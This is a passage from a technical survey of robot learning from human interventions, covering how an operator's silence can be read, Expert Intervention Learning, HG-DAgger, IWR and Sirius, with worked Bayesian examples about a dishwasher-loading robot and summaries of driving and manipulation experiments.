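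*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when teachers know how the learner will interpret their silence. Twenty-six volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent 30% of the time. After two videos, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would now take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then rated mirror images of the same two videos, so the researchers could compare ratings of identical moves without the volunteers recognizing them. A learning program used the ratings to guide its choice of moves over 1,000 games.

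Treating silence as "good" produced better play than treating it as "bad", even with the teachers who had heard that silence would mean "bad". Some of this benefit came from the quality of the recorded moves, whatever the teachers meant by silence. Cederborg and colleagues found that labeling every move in the videos "good" worked better than labeling every move "bad", because the recorded moves were better than random ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that people naturally mean "good" when they say nothing. Reading silence as approval could also help a robot that is already fairly competent, even if its operators don't mean approval.

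The instructions for the "no mistake" group also show how hard it is to define what silence means. Teachers were told to press the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man could have done better, but were allowed to stay silent when it was doing reasonably well. These instructions conflict when a move is passable but could be better. On one of the two boards, this group's ratings led to an average score of 371, compared with 413 for ratings given without any instruction about silence and 410 for the other group. Cederborg and colleagues suspect that the instruction disrupted a natural tendency to treat silence as positive, though the conflict might explain some of the lower score.

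The meaning of silence may vary between teachers. Some may stay silent when an action is acceptable but not the best, and others when it is bad but not a critical mistake. For other teachers, silence may be no use at all.

### How much one silence is worth

Bayes' rule can quantify how much an engineer can learn from an operator's silence. Suppose the dishwasher robot's placements are still 20% clean, 50% clumsy and 30% drops, but a more realistic operator stays silent on 98% of clean placements, 95% of clumsy ones and 10% of drops. If the engineer can see from the log only that the operator was silent, how likely is it that the placement was clean?

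For each type of placement $q$, multiply its original probability by the chance of silence, then divide by the total:

$$\Pr(q\mid\text{silence})=\frac{\Pr(\text{silence}\mid q)\,\Pr(q)}{\sum_{q'}\Pr(\text{silence}\mid q')\,\Pr(q')}$$

| Placement | Before | Chance of silence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 98% | 0.196 | 28% |
| Clumsy | 50% | 95% | 0.475 | 68% |
| Drop | 30% | 10% | 0.030 | 4% |

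The products add up to 0.701, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Silence is strong evidence against a drop, whose probability falls from 30% to 4%. The probability of a clean placement rises from 20% to 28%, almost entirely because a drop has become less likely. Among placements that don't end in a drop, the clean share rises only from 28.6% to 29.2%, so silence is weak evidence of quality. The engineer should still consider a clumsy placement the most likely outcome.

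The strength of silence as evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of silence after a clean placement and the chance after a clumsy one, which is 98/95, or about 1.03. If the robot places the plate in exactly the same way every time, it would take 30 silences in a row before the engineer could consider clean as likely as clumsy. This assumes that the silences are independent and that the engineer knows the 98% and 95% rates precisely. If both rates were really 96%, no number of silences would help the engineer tell clean from clumsy.

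A takeover when the plate wasn't falling would be more informative. This operator interrupts 5% of clumsy placements and 2% of clean ones, so one takeover shifts the odds toward clumsy by a factor of 2.5. Those 30 silences together shift the odds toward clean by about the same factor.

If a pickier operator stayed silent on 90% of clean placements, 20% of clumsy ones and 2% of drops, one silence would move the probabilities to about 63% clean, 35% clumsy and 2% drop. Silence from this person is decent evidence of quality, because they usually step in on anything less than good. The engineer needs information from outside the log, such as a graded sample of silent placements, to know which kind of operator produced it.

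### When the difference doesn't matter

The best defense of learning from silence is that people often don't care which acceptable behavior they get. If all the behaviors an operator doesn't object to are equally fine, the robot loses nothing by not ranking them.

Robot tasks often have several workable solutions. In the Q-OIL study, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robots' final policies often favored actions that differed from people's corrections, and that these actions were at least as valuable. They attribute the difference to tasks that reward only success and so allow more than one approach, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An operator who is silent about both grasps has not omitted a needed correction.

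Learners can do worse when a teacher accepts only one way to succeed. Cederborg and colleagues compared their volunteers with a simulated teacher that knew one winning Pac-Man strategy and marked departures from it as bad, even moves that would also have won. Learners guided by the volunteers' uninstructed ratings scored higher on both boards (462 against 444 and 413 against 372), probably because the volunteers recognized several ways to win.

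The defense works when the operator is indifferent among the behaviors they let pass, but it fails when they are merely tolerant, because a tolerant operator prefers some behaviors to others and hasn't said so. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a switch that makes the robot do the job the other way, takes no effort to use and has no drawbacks. An operator who has been putting up with crooked plates would flip it at once, while one who is indifferent between left and right grasps would have no reason to.

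The operator's indifference also has to reflect the interests of everyone the behavior affects. The operator may not mind how the plates lean, while the person who unloads the machine finds them chipped. Small differences also mustn't add up to a large problem. One plate that blocks the next slot is a small nuisance, but if the robot places every plate that way, half the dishes won't fit.

Where these conditions hold, any behavior the operator allows is good enough. Otherwise, silence can still keep the robot away from drops, but the robot needs something other than the interventions to choose among the remaining behaviors, as Pronovost and colleagues show in general terms.

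## Learning a region of good enough behavior

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) is a training method that takes an operator's silence to mean only that the robot's behavior was good enough to leave alone. Spencer and colleagues presented it in July 2020. The same team's later paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), added full proofs and an experiment with an inconsistent operator. The team had in mind tasks such as driving, which a robot can do in several ways when the user doesn't care which.

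They argue that a robot can only learn to act optimally everywhere if it asks the operator about every situation, but that it needs to ask much less if it can settle for good enough. It can then learn a *level set* of the value function, which is like a contour line on a map, instead of the whole function. A hiker who knows where the 500-meter contour runs can tell which ground lies below 500 meters, but not which of two spots below it is lower. EIL is similarly meant to find where acceptable behavior ends, without working out how good each acceptable behavior is.

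### Sorting the log

Spencer and colleagues assume that the operator has in mind a region $G$ of good enough behavior and leaves the robot alone while it stays inside $G$, even if they would have acted differently. $G$ works like HG-DAgger's permitted set, except that it contains state-action pairs instead of states. Swinging a plate quickly toward the rack can therefore be outside $G$ even if moving it slowly from the same position is inside.

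After each attempt, EIL sorts the recorded steps into three datasets:

- **Good enough:** the robot's steps during silence, except those just before a takeover.
- **Bad:** the robot's last steps before a takeover. The engineer can add the first steps of the correction, when the robot may still be in trouble.
- **Correction:** everything the operator did during the takeover.

An early step in an operator's correction can be bad but still worth copying. If a plate is already slipping, for example, no action is good, but the operator's is still the best one available.

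The engineer chooses how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Suppose the dishwasher robot carries a plate for 100 steps before the operator takes over, and the engineer marks the last 15 as bad. If the plate began to tip at step 71, 15 steps of tipping are labeled "good enough". A window of 50 steps would cover all the tipping but also mark 20 harmless steps as bad.

### From labels to a score

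EIL uses these datasets to train a score, $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. The score is a cost, so lower is better, which is the reverse of the action values used so far. The policy picks the action with the lowest score:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\min_a Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Despite the letter $Q$, the score isn't a total of expected future rewards. The operator supplies no rewards, and nothing in the training makes the scores of successive steps fit together as action values must. The training only enforces three constraints, each with a loss that penalizes violations:

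| Data | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | $Q_\theta(s,a)\le B$ | $\max(0,\;Q_\theta(s,a)-B)$ |
| Bad | $Q_\theta(s,a)>B$ | $\max(0,\;B-Q_\theta(s,a))$ |
| Correction | $Q_\theta(s,a)<Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a'))$ |

These are *hinge losses*, which are zero when the score is within the limit and otherwise grow in proportion to the violation. With $B=0$, a silent step has a loss of 0.4 if its score is 0.4, and zero if its score is −0.1 or −10.

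The total loss is $\ell=\ell_B+\lambda\,\ell_C$, where $\ell_B$ combines the losses for good enough and bad steps, $\ell_C$ is the loss for corrections, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the corrections loss.

Spencer and colleagues set $B$ to 0 and say its exact value doesn't matter. The score includes an adjustable constant, so training can shift all the scores until the operator's own limit falls at 0. Acceptable behavior then scores below 0 whether the operator is strict or lenient, so a negative score shows only that the behavior met that operator's standard, which may be low.

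Training then repeats DAgger's cycle of running the policy, adding the new data to the old and retraining. At the end, the engineer keeps whichever policy did best on validation data.

### What the guarantee covers

Spencer and colleagues prove that after $N$ rounds, at least one of the parameter settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\ell(s,a,\theta)\right]\le \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

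The left side is the policy's expected loss on the behavior it produces itself, which is what matters once the robot is running. On the right, $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss, across all the rounds, of the best single setting chosen in hindsight. The *average regret*, $\gamma_N$, is how much worse the actual sequence of settings did on average. Retraining on all the data each round drives the regret toward zero, which makes the method *no-regret*. The bound holds because the average loss of the $N$ policies is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$, and the best of them can't be worse than the average.

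The same theorem applies to either part of the loss. With $\ell_B$ alone, a yes-or-no signal such as an emergency stop is enough. With $\ell_C$ alone, which is HG-DAgger's case, the theorem guarantees only that the robot will copy recoveries well. Spencer and colleagues construct an example in which going left leads to trouble and going right avoids it. A robot that always goes left and then copies the operator's recovery perfectly has zero correction loss, although the operator has to step in every time. Similarly, a dishwasher robot could tip every plate and have zero correction loss if it copied the operator's catch perfectly. Adding $\ell_B$ penalizes the tipping, which is a strong argument for learning from when operators step in as well as from what they do.

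However, a low loss doesn't guarantee good behavior. If every action in every state scores exactly $B$, all three published hinge losses are zero, and the policy has no basis for choosing between a clean placement and a drop. Adding a margin would rule this out, for example by requiring bad steps to score at least 1 above $B$ and good steps at least 1 below.

To get its fastest rate, where regret shrinks roughly as $1/N$, the proof also assumes strongly convex losses, which plain hinge losses aren't. The usual fix is to penalize large weights, but when $B=0$ and the score is a weighted sum of features, this would make the useless all-zero score the unique optimum. The robots in the experiments did learn to drive, so something else must have kept training from reaching that solution, and their performance is better evidence for EIL than the theorem is.

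### Which acceptable action the robot picks

Even a score that separates good enough from bad can rank the good enough actions in any order. Here are two ways to score the dishwasher robot's placements, with $B=0$:

| Placement | Label | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Good enough | −2 | −1 |
| Clumsy | Good enough | −1 | −2 |
| Drop | Bad | 1 | 1 |

Both scorings have zero loss on these data. The policy always picks the action with the lowest score, so the robot places every plate cleanly under the first scoring and clumsily under the second. The original robot placed 20% of plates cleanly. Training it to zero EIL loss could raise that share to 100% or lower it to zero.

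The order may come from the starting scores. Suppose each placement has its own independent score, and before training a clean placement scores 3 and a clumsy one −1. Silence after clean placements pushes their score down to 0, where the loss disappears and training stops. The clumsy score was already below 0, so it stays at −1. The robot now prefers clumsy placements only because they happened to start with a lower score.

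The features can also determine how acceptable actions are ranked. Most scores are computed from shared features, so evidence about one action changes the scores of others. If tilt is one of the features and dropped plates tilt badly, training can push the scores of drops above 0 by penalizing tilt more heavily. That also makes a clumsy placement score worse than a clean one. The robot then learns something about quality within the acceptable set, but only because the fault that provokes takeovers is a larger version of the fault the operator tolerates. If the operator steps in only when the arm moves too fast, the robot doesn't learn this about tilt from the takeovers.

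Corrections are the remaining source, and the only one where the operator directly ranks one action above the others. But they come from states the robot reached by getting into trouble, and what works there may not suit ordinary placements. They may also be poor examples. In the Q-OIL recordings, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were further from optimal than human demonstrations and didn't consistently improve the robot's situation. So the constraint that the operator's action must score lowest is doubtful for many real operators.

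EIL still meets its stated aim, since any choice inside $G$ avoids a takeover. But an operator who tolerates several behaviors and prefers some to others may get the one they like least. Pronovost and colleagues later worked out how much freedom to choose among tolerated behaviors is left to any method that learns only to avoid interventions.

### A small car and a right turn

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the car's planner compared 64 candidate paths, each covering 15 steps or about 3 meters, and executed the first step of the path with the lowest score. The score was a weighted sum of five terms: whether the path crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, its distance from the nearest obstacle, its distance from a rough reference path, and a constant. EIL had to learn the five weights.

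The car practiced a straight hallway and a sharp right turn separately. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration. In simulation, the operator was another set of weights on the same features, tuned by hand, and it took over whenever the car's chosen action scored above a threshold. In both places, EIL needed fewer operator samples and fewer samples overall to learn than behavior cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. The test favored EIL because the learner's score had the same form as the operator's and could in principle match it exactly.

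For the physical car, they used one human expert, whom they told to intervene as consistently as possible on the basis of collisions and "jerkiness" (how abruptly the steering angle changed). They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. These are the results for the right turn:

| Driver | Operator's samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
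| Behavior cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The sample columns show how much data each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The other two columns describe the driving of the final policies, after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

Spencer and colleagues say the physical car confirmed their simulation results, but the sample counts were reversed. On the car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 28% fewer operator samples than EIL and half as many samples overall. EIL's advantage was a smoother final policy, which was 38% less jerky than HG-DAgger's and only slightly jerkier than the human.

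They attribute the difference to the training data. HG-DAgger learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, and its car weaved. EIL could also learn from the smooth stretches the operator had left alone and from the jerky ones that led to takeovers. This explanation is plausible, especially because the operator had been told to intervene when the driving was jerky, so smoothness was part of the definition of good enough. But the comparison rests on one operator and one corner, and the published figures include no measure of spread. Behavior cloning produced the smoothest driving but never stopped colliding, so smoothness alone is weak evidence that a policy is good.

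### What the operator does and what they let pass

When the human drove, the car stayed 0.675 meters from obstacles on average. The EIL policy stayed 0.396 meters away, 41% closer, and Spencer and colleagues describe it as good enough for the expert not to intervene. The operator therefore accepted driving quite different from their own. An engineer who had only the silent stretches could not tell how much room the operator leaves when they are driving.

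Something other than tolerance must explain part of the 28-centimeter gap, because the two methods that didn't learn from silence also came too close to obstacles. Behavior cloning learned only from the human's driving, and its car drove closer to obstacles than EIL's. HG-DAgger ignored silence, and its car stayed only 4 centimeters further out than EIL's. The most likely cause is the planner that all three methods shared, which scored each path partly by its distance from a reference path that could run through obstacles. The operator's instructions also matter, because they mentioned collisions and jerkiness but not clearance.

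The gap also doesn't show that the operator disliked the closer driving. People may leave extra room to allow for their own steering errors and not expect a robot to do the same. Research on full-size cars is divided on whether people want a car to drive as they do. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite two studies in which drivers preferred a style like their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one. Under either preference, a distance of 0.396 meters would be closer than the operator wanted, so the operator would have tolerated it rather than approved of it. But these findings may not apply to someone watching a small car go round a corner, who has less to lose than someone sitting in a full-size one.

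Schwager and colleagues averaged the driver's behavior with the car's instead of choosing between them. In a driving simulator, 43 people drove a 4.5-kilometer route with a system that controlled the car's speed. They could override it with the pedals or change its set speed. Based on EIL's idea that bad behavior begins before the takeover, the adaptive version extended each pedal correction backward by up to 3 seconds. It then set the new speed halfway between its old profile and the driver's, and smoothed the result. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with an intervention fell from about 55% to 23%.

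Everyone tried the adaptive system second, so practice may have contributed to the result, and the study didn't test a version that copied the driver exactly. The results still suggest that a correction can show which direction to move in without showing where to stop. Participants gave the original system a respectable 3.69 even though they intervened for more than half of the drive, so frequent intervention doesn't necessarily mean strong dissatisfaction.

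### Strict, lenient and inconsistent operators

Schwager and colleagues decided against EIL-style policy learning itself because it needs consistent interventions, which ordinary drivers don't provide. In earlier recordings, drivers regularly intervened on a few particular curves but not on similar ones. A score based on features such as curvature can't easily represent that habit.

Spencer and colleagues simulated two departures from the ideal operator. They first varied the strictness of a perfectly consistent operator, using five thresholds from −1 (strict) to 1 (lenient), and measured the car's error after 200 steps. An intermediate level of intervention kept both the error and the operator's workload low. A very strict operator takes over so early that the car makes few mistakes to learn from, and has to do more of the driving. If the operator never gives up control, EIL becomes behavior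 cloning. A very lenient operator provides almost no corrections, so the car learns little. Spencer and colleagues conclude that "less is more" for an operator who can be patient, but only up to a point.

The best setting is in units of the hand-tuned score, so it doesn't translate into advice for a person. The error measure compares the car's action with the operator's preferred action, even when both are acceptable. A car could therefore satisfy a lenient operator completely and still have a high error.

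The inconsistent operator appeared only in the 2021 paper, in CarRacing, a simulated racing game. This operator was a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that both drove the car and determined when to intervene. It often gave very different scores to moments that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled "good enough" and some good ones "bad". EIL and HG-DAgger learned from fewer samples than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving.

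Spencer and colleagues blame the inconsistent scores and add that the training problem had no unique solution, so the result depended heavily on the starting weights. The first explanation also applies to HG-DAgger, since erratic takeovers produce erratic corrections. The second applies even when the operator is consistent, because the flat part of the hinge loss still leaves many solutions.

Real people may look inconsistent to EIL while following a stable rule. If they react to a lack of progress, as in the model by Teegavarapu and colleagues, they can take over after half a second of poor progress and stay silent after half a second of good progress, even when the robot takes the same action in the same state. EIL would put that action in the "bad" data in the first case and the "good enough" data in the second, because $G$ does not depend on history. In 2020, Spencer and colleagues planned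 a user study to test EIL with less consistent people, but the 2021 paper still relied on a single trained human and the simulated network.

### Late takeovers and later methods

The most direct later test concerns operators who step in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, told human operators supervising simulated cars to allow more error as the policy improved. Operators also sometimes stepped in late because they missed a mistake or waited to see whether the car would recover. On a four-lane highway, the EIL policy covered an average of 130 distance units and crashed or left the road in every run. HG-DAgger averaged 510 units and crashed or left the road in 85% of runs, while Zhu and colleagues' own method averaged 928 units and did so in 34%.

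EIL also drove faster than those two. Zhu and colleagues think that with late takeovers, much of the behavior before the bad window was already dangerous, so labeling it "good enough" made the score too optimistic. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps, but neither solved the problem. They found that marking all 30 steps as bad also worked poorly, because the window contained both safe and unsafe actions. Their reported version applied the label "good enough" only to steps outside the 30-step window. Spencer and colleagues had expected a badly chosen window to degrade EIL gradually to HG-DAgger's level, but here EIL fell far below that level.

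EIL did better at a simulated roundabout, where it completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger (61% for both) and crashed or left the road less often (30% against 36%). Lateness may not fully explain its failure on the highway. When Zhu and colleagues removed the part of their method that penalizes departures from the operator's actions, the reduced method also drove too fast and ended 99% of its runs early. A cost function learned only from the pattern of interventions may be too loosely constrained, even when the method allows for delay.

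The full method asks operators to rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. It then ranks a stretch that led to a takeover as worse than a silent one only if the operator was at least as strict during the silent one. A distracted operator's silence therefore no longer counts as proof that the robot did better than in a stretch a stricter operator interrupted. The method still doesn't compare silent stretches with each other.

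Other researchers have tried to rank the actions within the acceptable set. MILE, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, replaces the sharp boundary with a probability of intervention. Its loss for a silent step shrinks as the estimated benefit of taking over falls, but never reaches zero. Silence therefore always affects how the robot ranks acceptable actions, but how much depends on the assumed shape of the probability curve, which the operator hasn't confirmed.

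Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, use a separate task reward instead. They object that EIL judges the quality of each step using a hand-set parameter and ignores expected future reward. In ReIL, the robot maximizes the task reward while staying within the set of behavior the operator accepts. To enforce that limit, ReIL stops counting future reward at an intervention and gives the intervention a lower value than anything the robot could get by avoiding it.

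In Parnichkun and colleagues' tests with a small indoor robot, each step earned 1, finishing earned 40, and an intervention earned 0, with a discount factor of 0.95. If the operator stays silent throughout, an attempt that finishes in 20 steps is worth about 27.5, and one that finishes in 40 is worth about 22.7. The reward therefore ranks silent attempts by speed, which helps if the operator cares about speed, but someone still had to decide that and write it into the reward. When ReIL and HG-DAgger trained on the same recorded data for avoiding obstacles, the ReIL robot needed 0.27 operator steps per attempt, compared with 1.00 for HG-DAgger, and steered more smoothly. Parnichkun and colleagues didn't test EIL.

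## Training a robot to copy what its operator let pass

EIL only requires that a step score on the acceptable side of a limit when the operator stays silent. A simpler approach is to treat the robot's actions during that silence as demonstrations and clone them along with the operator's corrections. If the dishwasher robot leaned one plate against another and nobody stepped in, that placement becomes an example of how to load a dishwasher.

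### How much each step counts

In 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which splits the data into corrections and everything else, then trains on equal numbers of steps from each. Corrections are usually the smaller part, so each correction step gets more weight. The reasoning is that corrections show how to get through bottlenecks, such as the slot of the coffee machine, while the robot's own steps keep the new policy close to the old one.

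Sirius, which Liu and colleagues built two years later, divides the data more finely. Corrections again make up half of what the policy trains on. The 15 actions before each takeover, which cover the roughly two seconds the operator took to react, get no weight. Demonstrations keep the same share they have in the dataset, and the robot's other actions, which the operator let pass, make up the rest.

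In both methods, the weight of a step is its class's target share divided by its actual share. Here are the weights for an invented log:

| Data | Share of the log | Weight in IWR | Weight in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 0.59 | 1 |
| Silence | 60% | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Corrections | 15% | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Both methods weight a correction step roughly six times as heavily as a silent one, but they give every silent step the same weight, whether the placement was clean or clumsy.

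With three operators and a simulated coffee machine, IWR raised the success rate from 52% to 87.5% over three rounds of supervision, while HG-DAgger reached 69.6%. Training on complete demonstrations that took a similar amount of human effort reached 64.9%. Liu and colleagues reported that Sirius beat the best earlier methods, including IWR, by 8% in simulation and 27% on a physical robot, with one operator per task. Later systems have improved on Sirius. In *ARMADA* (2025), the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher level and differed in much more than its use of silence.

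### Silent stretches in large robot models

Engineers now retrain much larger models on similar mixtures. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught a 2-billion-parameter model to fold cardboard boxes. After fine-tuning on 10 hours of demonstrations, its performance was only 24%. They then ran rounds of supervised practice, each producing 1 to 1.5 hours of data, and retrained the model on a mixture of 80% earlier data, 10% new corrections and 10% everything else from the new episodes. Corrections made up about 30% of the first round's data and 15% of the second's, so the mixture gave each correction step about 2.3 times the weight of one of the robot's own steps in the first round and 5.7 times in the second.

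Allshire and colleagues found that this mixture worked better than training on whole episodes or on corrections alone. Part of the reason was the recording setup, which had nothing to do with silence. They had recorded the demonstrations inside a cage and the corrections outside it, so a policy trained only on corrections could learn to rely on the cage's absence.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, describes a graded version of Sirius's scheme. Corrections get the highest weight. Silent stretches get a low weight because the author considered the behavior in them mostly fine, and therefore a source of little new information. That weight falls to zero over the five seconds before a takeover.

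Other researchers have measured what happens when every action counts equally. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their baseline copied all of the robot's own actions and all corrections at full weight. Their own method estimates how many steps remain until success. It gives more weight to stretches that shorten the remaining path, and none to stretches that make too little progress or slip back too far along the way. These are the success rates for fitting a graphics card into its slot:

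| Model | Before practice | Copy everything, after three rounds | Weight by progress, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0% | 63% | 92% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 55% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 14% | 35% |

Copying everything clearly helped, but copying selectively helped much more. The data included failed attempts, so the baseline copied some outright errors as well as mediocre work that an operator had tolerated.

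Some systems don't copy silent stretches, or copy them only selectively. *AutoIntervene* trains only on operator-controlled segments of successful attempts. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the behavior that led up to a failure as expert supervision. Amin and colleagues always label corrections as good, but use a learned value function to evaluate the robot's own actions.

### What copying does to a policy

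Given enough data, a cloned policy takes each action as often as that action appears in its training set. Suppose the training set contains only the silent actions of an old policy $\pi$. An action appears there often if the old policy took it often and the operator usually let it pass. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{silence}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{silence}\mid s,a')}$$

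Training a robot to copy the actions its operator let pass multiplies each action's old probability by the chance that the operator stays silent about it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyze the same formula for policies that copy their own successful attempts, with the chance of success in place of the chance of silence.

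The dishwasher robot starts with 20% clean placements (worth 10), 50% clumsy ones (worth 6) and 30% drops (worth 0), so its mean value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.0. The perfect operator interrupts every drop and nothing else, so the shares that pass are 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Dividing by their total of 0.7 gives 28.6% clean, 71.4% clumsy and no drops. The mean value rises to about 7.1.

That improves the policy, but further rounds of copying don't. The robot still makes two clean placements for every five clumsy ones. In the next round the operator has nothing to interrupt, so every action has a 100% chance of silence and the formula returns the same policy. The mean value stays at 7.1, even though the robot can already make placements worth 10. Copying also can't introduce a better placement that the old policy never made, because an action with zero probability stays at zero.

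Brun and Sun prove that, under mild conditions, repeatedly copying successes converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took. If silence replaces success, "best" means least likely to provoke an intervention, and clean and clumsy placements count equally if the operator lets both pass. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that copying successes exactly can't lower the success rate, and that when it fails to help, it hardly changes the policy, as in the dishwasher robot's second round. This guarantee covers only the quantity used for filtering, here the chance of silence. If an operator interrupted fast, clean placements because they looked risky and let slow fumbling pass, copying would raise the chance of silence and lower the policy's value.

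A less perfect operator, who stays silent on 98% of clean placements, 95% of clumsy ones and 10% of drops, gives the robot a little more to learn from. One round of copying gives a mean value of about 6.9, since a few drops remain. The ratio of clean to clumsy placements then grows by about 3% per round, provided that each round copies only the latest policy's actions that the operator let pass. Clean placements would overtake clumsy ones after 30 rounds and reach 90% after about 100, but ordinary training error could easily hide such a small effect.

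The formula also assumes a policy that can represent several actions in the same situation. Mandlekar and colleagues define the loss as the squared distance between the policy's single output and the recorded action, which is minimized by the average of the recorded actions for that situation. A policy trained that way on upright and leaning plates would output an action in between, which may be worse than either.

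### When corrections join the data

Corrections can break the deadlock because they add actions that didn't come from the old policy. Suppose the operator takes over early enough to place the plate from the same position, so the correction shows what to do there. Suppose also that corrections make up half the training data, as in IWR and Sirius. After the first round, the robot no longer drops plates and the operator makes no new corrections, so each later round combines the old corrections with new actions that the operator let pass.

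| Training data | Clean placements after one round | Mean value after one round | Mean value after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence only | 29% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Half silence, half clean corrections | 64% | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Half silence, half clumsy corrections | 14% | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The robot approaches the best placement it could make if the corrections are clean. Clumsy corrections leave it worse off than if the engineer had discarded them, and after one round its share of clean placements has fallen below the initial 20%. Over many rounds, the corrections determine where the policy ends up, because the silent half of the data reproduces what the policy is doing at the time. In the first round, the corrections raise the mean value only if their average value is above 7.1.

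Giving corrections half the weight therefore relies on the operator's skill. Liu and colleagues assume that corrections are good, but the Q-OIL recordings give reason to doubt this. An operator trying to stop a plate from breaking may well put it down crooked.

Cloned policies pick up such differences. Allshire and colleagues trained one T-shirt-folding policy on demonstrations from many people, tagged by person. The policy finished 8 of 10 shirts when prompted with the tag of a quick, proficient operator, and 5 of 10 with the tag of a slower, less proficient one. Ten shirts per condition is a small sample, but the folds also looked like those of the tagged operator.

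Many real corrections help less than the example suggests because they start after the plate has begun to slip, so the robot learns to rescue a slipping plate rather than to place one well. In that case its ordinary placements stay at 7.1, unless the network generalizes from rescues to placements.

### Why engineers do it anyway

Training a robot on the behavior its operator did not interrupt takes almost no extra effort, because the robot produces the data while it works and nobody has to label it. This method also filters out the behavior that operators interrupt most, and for an unreliable robot, removing that behavior may be most of what matters.

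The main technical argument for keeping the robot's own steps in the training set is that this protects behavior that already works. A policy retrained only on corrections can change a lot in situations the corrections don't cover. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that it will then make new mistakes in places where the operator has never shown it what to do. Including the robot's own steps holds the new policy near the old one, so the robot keeps arriving in states for which corrections exist.

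*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) also supports this. Before adapting a pretrained model to a new robot, the researchers had it attempt familiar tasks, then trained it on equal parts of these attempts and expert demonstrations. Many of the attempts failed, but they still helped the model retain its earlier abilities. So a robot's own actions can help prevent forgetting even when they aren't good.

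*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds that a robot's own actions make better training material than human ones because they are closer to what the policy produces. That probably makes them easier to learn, but it also limits what the policy can learn from them, since it already produces them.

The main argument for copying and the objection that it preserves mediocre habits rest on the same property. A policy that stays close to its predecessor keeps both its reliable grasp and its habit of setting plates down crooked. Giving silent steps less weight, as Sirius does, weakens both effects. To keep the grasp but correct the plate placement, the engineer needs a way to tell good silent steps from mediocre ones, such as the progress estimates that Li and colleagues use.

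### Which experiments isolate the silent data

Most of the impressive results don't show what the silent stretches contributed. An improvement from 52% to 87.5%, for example, combines the effects of the corrections, the silence and the choice of weights. Isolating the effect of the silence requires training on the same log with and without the silent stretches and changing nothing else.

Mandlekar and colleagues came fairly close. They trained each method on the datasets that the other methods had collected, so differences in the data couldn't explain the results. By the last round, operators had supplied about as many correction steps as there were demonstration steps, so HG-DAgger already drew about half its training data from corrections. IWR did too, but its other half included the robot's own steps. On the same data, IWR scored 6 to 13 points higher than HG-DAgger at threading a rod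 through a ring and 16 points higher at making coffee. When they pooled all the threading data without reweighting, the lead over HG-DAgger shrank to 3 to 5 points, presumably because the robot's steps diluted the corrections.

This is decent evidence that the robot's own steps are worth keeping. But it comes from three training runs per method in the threading task, and results often differed by several points between runs. IWR's robot data also included the bad moments just before takeovers, not only periods of true silence.

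Liu and colleagues varied the share of corrections until no robot data remained. Success peaked when corrections were half the data and fell beyond that, which suggests that some silent data helps. But each step both removed silent data and gave corrections more weight, so either change could have caused the decline. In another test, they capped the memory at 500 attempts out of more than 3,000 for one task and 1,600 for another. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. A robot may need some silent data to avoid forgetting, but most of it seems redundant.

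The experiments by Allshire and colleagues and by Li and colleagues don't isolate silence, because of the cage in one case and the failed attempts in the other.

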